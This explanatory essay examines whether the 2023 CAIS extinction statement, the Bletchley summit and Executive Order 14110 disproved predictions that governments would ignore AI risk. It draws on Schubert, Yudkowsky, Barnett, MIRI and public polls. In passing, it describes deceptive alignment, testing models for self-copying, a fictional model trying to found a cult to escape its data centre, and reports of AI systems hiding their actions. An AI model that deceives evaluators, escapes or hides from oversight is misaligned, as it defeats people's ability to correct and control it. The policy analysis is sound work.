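# How the 2023 CAIS Statement, Bletchley Summit and Executive Order 14110 Changed Views on Whether Governments Would Act on AI Risk

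## What had people predicted, and what happened in 2023?

The sleepwalk prediction is the forecast that governments and publics will ignore catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), or will respond too late or too weakly to matter. Before 2023, many of the people most worried about advanced AI planned on something like this assumption. They feared that future systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon that kills millions. Between May and November 2023, leading AI scientists signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced models. In the same period, Britain and the United States founded institutes to test such models, and President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required their developers to report to the federal government. Some observers, including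 the researcher Matthew Barnett in an essay that November, concluded that the prediction had failed. Others thought that little of substance had changed.

People who predicted that governments would not act on AI risk have meant two different things, and the dispute over whether they were right depends largely on which one is meant. One is that governments will not take notice, because ministers will treat the danger as science fiction until it is too late. The other is that governments will not do enough, even if they take notice. A single serious summit is strong evidence against the first prediction. The second is much harder to test because nobody knows how much would be enough. That depends on how hard alignment is, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Modest rules might be enough if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, a government could take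 a dozen sensible steps and still fall short. Governments have held summits on climate change for decades, for example, and many people still judge the response too weak.

### Schubert's argument

The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a general reason to distrust forecasts of this kind in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict the future have a "sleepwalk bias": they tend to underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to head off a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected environmental collapse and the exhaustion of natural resources, and in the 1990s many people expected computers that stored the year as two digits to fail at the turn of the millennium (the Y2K problem). Schubert thought that catastrophe was possible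 in most or all of these cases, and that people averted it through hard work.

He offered two causes. Extrapolating a trend takes less effort than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. Strictly, a prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone acts. A commenter on the post gave the example of Thomas Malthus, who claimed that food would run out if the population grew without limit, but is remembered for predicting that it would run out.

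Schubert also suggested why someone might predict disaster outright rather than say "disaster will follow if nobody acts". Everyone knows that somebody will do something, so the conditional warning moves few listeners. A flat prediction moves more of them, and if it moves enough, they prevent the disaster and the prediction turns out false. This makes the sleepwalk prediction for AI harder to score. Someone who said in 2016 that governments would do nothing may have been making a forecast or trying to prompt action, and if governments later acted, a wrong forecast would look the same as a successful warning.

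Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, presented it as one consideration among several, which stronger ones might outweigh. He allowed that people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable collapse) might already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected, and he warned that optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. In April 2016 he listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. People may not see a danger in time because it arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or matters too little to voters beside more immediate concerns. They may also see it but fail to deal with it, because rival parties are in conflict or each leave the work to others, or because the problem is technically harder than it looked. These conditions match the attention and adequacy forms quite well. He gave the 2008 financial crisis and artificial general intelligence (AGI),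 meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as possible examples of dangers that are hard to observe, so he thought sleepwalking might really happen with AI.

Several readers objected to the evidence. One listed disasters that people did walk into: the First World War, after more than a month of diplomatic crisis; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union; the sinking of the *Titanic*, which had too few lifeboats; and the crash of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases and claimed only that people expect them more often than they occur. Another reader pointed out that testing for the bias would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, along with their outcomes, and that nobody had gathered one. Schubert and his critics all relied on hand-picked examples. The bias remains a plausible hypothesis and gives some reason to lower a confident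 forecast of inaction, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Three statements of the prediction

In a 2013 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued against the common hope that some striking event will make everyone see the truth and then agree with one's own views on policy. One of his examples was the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey's belief that a rejuvenated mouse would set off a vast public project to rejuvenate people. Another was the belief that society would take AI safety seriously once AI became sophisticated enough. Yudkowsky expected neither. He thought each advance in AI would look to most people like the previous press release, and those who already talked about robot overlords would keep doing so. A few younger scientists might change their minds. People in power would use the event to argue for policies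 that already had political support, and would not even consider the new policy.

This is a strong version of the prediction, since it covers both whether people would pay attention and whether they would do enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the replies. He thought it very likely that AI researchers, and the elites who listen to them, would see human-level AI coming and make good-faith attempts to limit the harm. He put a few years' warning at the very short end of what he expected. The sleepwalk prediction was common among people who worried about AI, but some competent people in the same circle already disagreed with it a decade before 2023.

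Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why there is "no fire alarm" for AGI offered an explanation for why people might not act on AI risk. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned calm. Yudkowsky thought people hold back because they fear looking foolish. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows about the fire, so they can leave without embarrassment. He argued that AI would never give such a signal. People could always dispute what each advance meant, and eminent researchers would keep saying AGI was decades away because they judged by how hard their own work felt with that year's tools.

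Read strictly, Yudkowsky's claim is only that people would never agree, before the end, that AGI was close. That leaves open whether worry about AGI could become more respectable, and he mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a respected figure who already shared that worry. But he also expected any general panic to arise by coincidence and bad reasoning, and to focus on relatively trivial dangers, which leaves little room for a sensible government response.

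The third statement is an imagined history of the coming decades, which the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 to get a feel for what fairly rapid AI progress would be like. In the 2030s of his story, hackers steal and publish a drug-design model, and unknown people use it to make a pathogen that kills about a thousand people after they release it at Dubai airport. No major legislation follows, and "after a week the incident is forgotten." The public also loses interest in a language model's attempt to found a cult that will free it from its data centre.

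Governments in Hobbhahn's story are sometimes active, though. In the 2020s, officials are too busy with scams, liability cases and privacy complaints to pass any basic law. Later the public demands regulation, as it did of banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that achieve almost nothing beyond better poll ratings. The story therefore includes both a failure of attention to individual accidents and a failure to pass adequate laws. Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the details.

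### From laughter to an executive order

In the spring of 2023, the prediction that governments would not pay attention to AI risk still looked right. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, recalled in *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that June. By then CAIS had published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

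Who signed the CAIS statement mattered more than what it said. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, both signed. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies then at the front of the field, and hundreds of other scientists and public figures from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. The statement contained no policy and did not oblige its signatories to do anything, and the chief executives did not promise to slow their own work. Its effect was on the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming absurd. Of all the year's events, it came closest to Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm, because it showed everyone that the leading figures in the field were worried and willing to say so publicly, though it did not indicate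 how near the danger was.

Politicians responded quickly, at least in words. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety noted that the Biden administration's new research plan for AI called for work on the existential risk from AGI, a subject that had amused the press secretary a few months before.

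Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went beyond statements by instructing federal agencies to act. A president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's 36-page text in the Federal Register, mostly sets tasks and deadlines for agencies. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

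Section 4.2 reached the companies. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or that showed an intent to develop one, to report to the government on a continuing basis. A company had to report:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it secured them;
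- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until NIST finished its guidelines, the reports had to include any tests the company had run of the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

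Executive Order 14110 defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is close to what AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. This was one of the more esoteric worries of Yudkowsky's circle, and it appeared in a presidential order ten years after his essay on why society would not come round to such concerns.

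Dangerous abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model, until the Commerce Department could define other conditions. The Federal Register text sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

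According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, probably no AI system at the time reached that number, although officials expected the next generation of models to do so. Section 4.2 required a company whose model exceeded the threshold only to inform the government. The company did not have to apply for a licence, and the section would not have barred it from releasing the model, however alarming the test results.

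The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, arguing that the country needed a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called important sections of the order a significant overreach, because earlier presidents had used the Act for concrete supply and production crises and not to regulate a technology. Biden separately used emergency economic powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Because the rules had yet to be proposed, this measure did not bind any cloud company when the order was issued.

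### The Bletchley summit and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park. The governments agreed a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories, including China, India and the United States, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and listed problems of control and alignment as a source of it. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but it is still hard to reconcile with the prediction that governments would ignore AI risk.

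The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and to build policies that could differ with national circumstances. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no budget or penalty, and the only future date it mentions is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again.

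The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records two bolder proposals from the discussions. One was that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The other was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. The participants put these off to later summits in South Korea and France, but they did agree on a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by Bengio.

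On 2 November a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. The chair's summary says the group agreed on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", and adds that the companies present would support independent evaluation of their next models. The agreed text, which the UK Government issued as *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. It says that ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in the capacity to carry them out. A company that later refused to hand over a model would not have broken any law or, on a close reading, any very definite promise.

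The two new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, were to do much of this work. The American institute was first presented publicly at the summit, which US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. It was to be part of NIST and support the Commerce Department's duties under Biden's order. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported that it would help develop standards for safety and testing, develop standards for marking AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test models. NIST began recruiting outside participants for a consortium the next day (NIST, 2023).

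Sunak had announced the British institute on 26 October. It made permanent a taskforce that had spent about four months building a team. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the House of Lords that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), opens by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's first goal was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. It had no power to act on what it found. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute was not a regulator, that it would treat its results as early warnings and would not certify any system as safe, and that companies would still decide whether to release their own models.

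## Why did some conclude that the prediction had failed?

On 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that society would give AI risk something close to the attention and care it deserved. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the people who had expected governments to do nothing regularly read one or the other.

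### Barnett's argument

Barnett found the sleepwalk prediction in many stories about AI catastrophe, usually as an unstated premise that he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, only a drastic move by a small group of AI safety researchers could change the outcome. His main explicit example was Hobbhahn's imagined history. Barnett quoted a comment in which Schubert had objected to that story, doubting that people would forget a deadly AI accident as they forget an oil spill. Schubert argued that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more, but that an AI accident would make them worry about the next one because few people understand the technology and it grows more powerful every year.

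Barnett thought the premise made more sense alongside an older picture of how advanced AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program that can improve itself and soon surpasses everyone. In that scenario, nobody would regulate the technology because it would have no visible effects until the last few weeks. By 2023 large companies were selling language models to the public, and Barnett thought the basement story, taken literally, had become very unlikely. Some LessWrong readers thought he dismissed too much. One replied that the debate had been about how few insights a superhuman program would need, not how many people would be working on it. Another still expected the final stage to take months, or possibly weeks.

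As evidence that people were paying attention, Barnett cited the CAIS statement, the executive order, the summit, which had only just opened, a congressional hearing, the heavy news coverage of chatbots, and an open letter that had called for a pause in training larger models. All of this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, so he expected governments to do more as it became powerful and frightening. He told one critic that he was making a claim about the direction of policy and was not calling the existing policies sufficient.

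He gave three reasons to expect the rules to tighten. First, people think ahead and often take the advice of well-informed experts. Second, AI would improve noticeably over several years, so researchers would have time to study failures in weaker models and demonstrate them to others. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by AI, so nobody has to persuade them of an unusual philosophy first. The second reason matters most. Attentive governments with good advisers can correct a weak rule given years, but attention and good advice help much less if the dangerous stage lasts a few weeks.

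Barnett thought the same reasons applied to deceptive alignment, which seemed the hardest case for his argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect governments to adopt any system of tests "robust to deceptive alignment". Barnett thought American rules would probably include sensible checks for deception by 2035. The commenter SammyDMartin pointed out that Britain's new AI safety institute already planned to test whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves, although nobody had yet found a real instance of deceptive alignment.

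Barnett reasoned that if substantial regulation was coming anyway, effective altruists should spend less effort on getting regulation and more on making it good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties, as a warning. The law made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying itself infringed no rights, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research while doing little about piracy. Barnett feared hasty AI rules of that kind more than inaction. He wanted policies that began modestly and grew stricter as evidence about alignment came in, and he was sceptical of broad public campaigns.

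### How wrong had the pessimists been?

Barnett also collected reactions to the executive order from people who followed AI policy. Aaron Bergman wrote that, as seen from five years earlier, the federal government had about a 1% chance of doing "something at least this good" relative to AI progress. David Manheim agreed, and said he was increasingly convinced that the world was getting into a position to deal with the risks, barring a very fast takeoff, though he still thought failure quite possible. Peter Wildeford agreed with Bergman but added that AI capabilities were also advancing faster than expected. Schubert concluded that if people thought this was a one-in-a-hundred outcome, their models had been "seriously wrong".

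Some invented numbers show how his inference works. Suppose that in 2018 someone put 80% credence in a pessimistic model of government, under which the events of 2023 had a 1% chance, and 20% in a rival model, under which they had a 40% chance. The joint probability of the pessimistic model and the events was 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, and that of the rival model and the events was 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. Once the events have happened, credence in the pessimistic model should fall from 80% to 0.008 / 0.088, or about 9%.

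The result depends heavily on the 1% chance that the pessimistic model gave the events. If it had given them 10%, the two models would each have ended at 50%. If both models had given them 40%, the pessimistic model would have stayed at 80%. That last case describes a person who always expected summits and declarations and doubted only that governments would do enough. Schubert's inference therefore works against someone who held the attention form of the sleepwalk prediction and was as surprised as Bergman. It has much less force against the adequacy form. It would also be a mistake to repeat the calculation for each event, because the statement, the summit and the order all responded to the same year of AI progress, and one made the next more likely.

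The 40% figure has some basis. SammyDMartin, who had argued since 2020 that people underrate strong responses to crises, wrote that 2023 was only about a 60th-percentile outcome by his own expectations, which implies about a 40% chance of something at least that good. He thought the pessimists had misread the previous years. It was obvious to them by 2021 that AI would transform the world, so when governments did nothing, they concluded that governments were incapable. He thought a simpler explanation was that ministers had not yet seen or understood the evidence that seemed obvious to specialists, and that once they did, they would act on it in some way, though not necessarily well.

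Another commenter, JWS, attributed the mistake partly to politics. He thought many people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI were libertarians who expected little from any government, and that they had treated AI risk as a technical problem and politics as irrelevant to it. Barnett replied that he broadly shared the libertarian bias but still found it odd to expect so little government action, because someone who thinks governments regulate too much should expect them to regulate a frightening new technology.

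### Others who changed their minds

People closer to Yudkowsky's view made similar admissions. A LessWrong commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been "far too pessimistic about governance" before ChatGPT, and that he and others had told them so at the time. One person who replied conceded that the basic idea of Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm" essay had turned out to be false, because some developments did alarm a good number of people and changed the situation. He resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric where no clear model supported it, but he still thought it pretty likely that governments would intervene in ways that made things catastrophically worse.

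These revisions did not always change people's overall fears by much. One respondent to the EA Forum discussion *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* had cut his estimate of the probability of doom from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way he had not predicted. His odds of doom fell from 3 to 7 to 1 to 3, which means he treated the evidence as only about 1.3 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that does not. In the invented example above, the ratio between the two models of government was 40 to 1. The two ratios are compatible because a person can learn a great deal about governments and still think the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is. The respondent was about to join Britain's AI safety institute, so he was not a typical observer.

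In early January 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz asked his followers in his weekly newsletter, *AI #45*, whether their estimates of doom had gone up or down over the year. About as many had gone up as down. But he saw nobody dispute that the world's reaction had been saner than expected, and Yudkowsky replied that the public reaction had been "more sensible than I expected". Several people whose estimates had fallen said instead that AI had progressed more slowly in 2023 than they had feared. Mowshowitz gave both reasons for lowering his own estimate, but thought the quality of the debate had slipped since the struggle over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023.

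The most consequential change was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which had spent most of the previous two decades on alignment. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. One reason was that its leaders had judged in 2020 that their main research programme had largely failed, and they no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. The other was a "glimmer of hope" from 2023. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide halt had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and non-specialists had reacted more reasonably than he expected. MIRI's leaders also thought that the CAIS statement and the public statements of Hinton and Bengio had shifted the Overton window.

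According to Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, senators invited the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and fifteen others to a forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), the field's slang for a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. The institute had based its earlier plans on officials being indifferent, but its plans now depended on persuading them. It still called its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of looked worse.

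### Did the public change its mind too?

The evidence that the wider public changed its mind in 2023 is much weaker. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, polled 2,407 American adults for the research group Rethink Priorities a few days after the statement came out. After adjusting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Yet 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April. A random adult from the June survey had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random adult from the April survey, where 50% would mean no difference.

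Respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Elsey and Moss warned that respondents might not understand what such numbers imply, and that people could agree with the statement without supporting any particular policy. Rethink Priorities found that, among those who disagreed with it, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many others thought different threats were more pressing.

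Fear of extinction from AI was already common before the CAIS statement. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A second survey that month, redesigned to avoid leading people towards that answer, produced the same figure. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. When YouGov (2023) asked again on 20 November, after the CAIS statement, the summit and the executive order, 43% were concerned. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The last survey had a margin of error of about four points, and these results do not show that the events of 2023 made the public more afraid of extinction.

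Unease about AI in general did rise. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it was 52% again in 2026. The question covers all concerns about AI, including jobs and privacy, and the jump came in ChatGPT's first full year, so the increase is weak evidence of what the scientists' warnings achieved.

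Concern about AI has not made it a leading political issue either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The share was higher in a 15-country survey that asked a looser question, with just over a third of people ranking AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that talk of extinction will not build the public movement that its authors want.

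These polls fit Barnett's claim that people readily care about AI safety. They fit less well with his expectation that growing popular fear would push governments into stricter rules, since politicians respond most to issues that decide votes. In 2023, at least, politicians acted without any rise in public fear of extinction. Scientists, officials and company executives were the ones whose views had visibly changed.

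### What moved governments?

Barnett inferred from the timing of the measures that their main cause was the new language models, not any special push by effective altruists. Several readers disagreed. One wrote on LessWrong that the policies "did not 'just happen'" and that people in AI safety had put a huge amount of work into them. On the EA Forum, Ulrik Horn noted that two institutes linked to the movement ranked above Chatham House, the long-established British think tank, in a survey of think tanks working on AI. SiebeRozendal distrusted the ranking, which had some obscure institutes near the top, but agreed with the broader point. He argued that years of groundwork had made it easy for Hinton and Bengio to read up on the arguments and speak openly about them.

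One way to test both accounts is to look at places where advocates had less influence, and at rules older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A LessWrong commenter suggested looking at China, where worry about extinction from AI was less prominent. The Chinese government began regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022. In 2023 it added measures on generative AI that made providers liable for what their systems generate, regulated training data, and required some providers to pass a security assessment. The EA Forum roundup *2023 news on AI safety, animal welfare, global health, and more* summarised these measures. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in 2023, was proposed in 2021.

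Neither account explains all of this. European and Chinese officials were writing AI rules before language models became famous, with little prompting from people worried about extinction. That supports Barnett's more general belief that governments regulate alarming technologies by default. But the same commenter observed that China's testing standard defined misbehaviour quite differently and did not focus on catastrophic risks. He thought Biden's order, by contrast, clearly showed the influence of the AI safety community, and that without that community the administration would have produced something closer to its earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered issues such as discrimination and privacy. The advocates' influence is more evident in the content of the American rules than in their existence.

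China is an imperfect control. Another commenter quoted a Chinese white paper from 2018 on the need to regulate AI systems that might threaten humans, and one from 2019 on the possibility of algorithms improving themselves. Still, the most plausible account is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave officials a reason to listen to arguments that advocates had made for years with little effect on governments, and that the advocates had proposals ready when officials did listen. The commenter from OpenAI suggested that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI, and cited Hinton and Bengio, who began to worry more once they thought AGI might really arrive.

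### Opposite lessons about advocacy

Why governments reacted matters for what advocates should do next. Further campaigning for regulation adds little if governments react to AI progress by themselves, but stopping would be a mistake if they reacted because people had spent years trying to persuade them. The first LessWrong critic wanted to do more of whatever had succeeded. Barnett answered that he was not urging complacency, only a higher bar for what deserved special effort. When another critic complained that his forecast could not show what would happen without advocates, he replied that such a prediction would have little value, because advocates would almost certainly intervene. That is reasonable as forecasting, but it leaves no direct test of his claim about what happens "by default".

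MIRI saw the same shift in opinion and concluded that it should speak to the public more, and more bluntly. In its communications strategy of May 2024, it said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expected ordinary politics to weaken any serious law into an ineffective compromise, so it wanted politicians to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". It also wanted to reach voters, because elected politicians try to please them. It left protests and grass-roots organising to others. Lisa Thiergart, who led MIRI's research, dissented and thought the institute would achieve more through technical work that regulators and company decision-makers could use.

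The two sides agreed about most of what had happened in 2023 but differed over how hard alignment is. Barnett saw no strong evidence that ordinary regulation would fail, so he thought a crude law adopted in a panic would do real harm and favored tightening regulation gradually. MIRI's leaders thought anything short of a halt, including a moderate and well-drafted law, would probably end in extinction. Barnett acknowledged that his objections to proposals for a pause often rested on this disagreement about alignment and not on how society would respond. One of his critics suspected that it also explained why they judged governments so differently.

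A third view is that the advocates' success is itself the problem. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* blames them for spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, which inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. It argues that they are now persuading Western governments of the same thing. A government that accepts this belief may restrain the technology, but it may also try to build it first.

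## Why did others doubt that anything of substance had changed?

Barnett's critics doubted that the measures of 2023 would do much to reduce AI risk, though few denied that governments had noticed it. Their reasons varied so much that an answer to one critic often does not address another's objection.

### Reports about reports

Zvi Mowshowitz read all of the order's nearly 20,000 words and wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The officials who received them would then write more reports. Apart from the companies' reporting duties, he found only two actions that seemed more than trivial: easier immigration for people with AI skills, and work on keeping the synthetic biology supply chain away from people who would misuse it.

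Mowshowitz thought the order was mostly drafted competently, but that its definition of AI was a bad mistake. The definition, borrowed from an existing statute, describes a system that makes predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether this covers a system that generates its own objectives, and whether it also covers an automatic toilet flusher. He also saw a danger that people would mistake the order for real action and that it would crowd out stronger measures. Even so, he told readers who feared extinction from AI that they should be glad of the order.

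Some critics thought the Bletchley Declaration lacked substance. A LessWrong commenter called it "super vague" and said it "just barely" mentioned problems of control. Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, credited Sunak with bringing China on board but saw the declaration as a statement of intent with no means of enforcement. Gary Marcus, in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, wanted "concrete implementation" from the summit, not another position paper. He thought the executive order had some enforcement power, though probably not enough. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also raised concerns about implementing the order. Its article *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Congress had failed to legislate, which left the work to understaffed agencies.

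Defenders answered that governments can build on limited measures. One reader of Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions thought the order mattered mainly because it brought terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into official use. The reader compared this with fire safety, where officials can easily pass a new rule for restaurants if they already know what a restaurant is and keep track of them all, but have a much harder time if the rule must first explain what a restaurant is. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond defended the compute threshold on other grounds. He argued that nobody can predict all the abilities of a very general model, so regulators cannot cover the danger by working through a list of uses.

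Governments did begin some practical work. In April 2024, a U.S. Senate (2024) letter on catastrophic AI risk cited the order's work on biological and cyber threats. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that its parent department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and that the institute itself had more than 30 technical researchers within a year. It had also begun testing leading companies' models before release.

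A new president can easily reverse an executive order, as Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who opposed this one, pointed out in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Trump reversed many of Obama's orders on his first day in office, and Biden reversed many of Trump's. Officials may still understand compute thresholds after a change of president, but the legal duty survives only if Congress writes it into law.

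### Would anything short of a halt count?

Some critics would have been just as worried under much stricter rules. One told Barnett that engineers who build something dangerous can usually explain how it works and predict what it will do, but that nobody could do this for advanced AI. Until someone could, "little short of a Stop" would do much to ease this critic's alarm. The critic found the 2023 measures slightly encouraging, but only because they made it a little more likely that governments would one day agree to halt AI development.

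Nate Soares of MIRI had applied the same standard just before the summit. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, such as testing and the security of model weights. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares called most of these requests fine but gave an F to each of the six companies he reviewed, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards AGI and valued tests mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

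Soares also said that governments should do more than question companies. He called for them to set thresholds for computation and capability, centralise and monitor AI chips, stop the development of better chips, and appoint independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes on everyone else. He also said they should plan for what to do when tests show danger. If a leading company found that it could not safely continue while small research groups were not far behind, stopping the leader would gain little time. Even someone quite hopeful about alignment could think the lack of such a plan a serious gap, since neither the order's reporting duty nor the Bletchley Declaration tells a government what to do after such a test result.

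The rest of the dispute is mostly about alignment and only secondarily about governments. If someone is 90% confident that alignment is too hard for anything but a halt to work, regulation that doesn't lead to a halt can raise their estimate of humanity's chances by at most ten percentage points, however well governments run it. The events of 2023 could show that officials are attentive and competent and still barely change that estimate. Barnett rejected any figure near 90%, so the same events meant much more to him.

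People who wanted a halt also disagreed about whether modest measures would bring it closer. Soares thought it good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause. *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes a contrary worry from a commenter, Joe Collman, who thought a halt much less likely if most influential people never learn that safety advocates consider it the ideal. Moderate proposals that leave this out might then draw support away from the policy their backers actually prefer.

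### Tests for the hard part

One LessWrong commenter liked the executive order and had not expected governments to get so much "directionally right". But the commenter still thought governments would probably miss deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model does well on tests of behaviour, so those tests cannot distinguish it from an honest one. The commenter thought that even the easier cases would require very burdensome tests unless researchers made large advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. People also use "deception" for several different problems, each of which may need its own test.

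The best reply to this is that Britain's institute planned from the start to test for deception, so officials had clearly understood the concern. But the institute did not yet have a reliable way to do this. In its founding paper, the UK Government conceded that tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities or establish that its safeguards work, and proposed research into why evaluators underestimate models.

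The institute's later results give both sides some support. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, its recent tests caught AI systems hiding their actions without being told to. Tests can evidently catch some deception, but they cannot show how much they miss. Barnett expected American regulators to require checks such as questioning a model after disturbing its weights and using a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any of them was foolproof, and regulators could adopt all of his checks and still miss the most dangerous cases.

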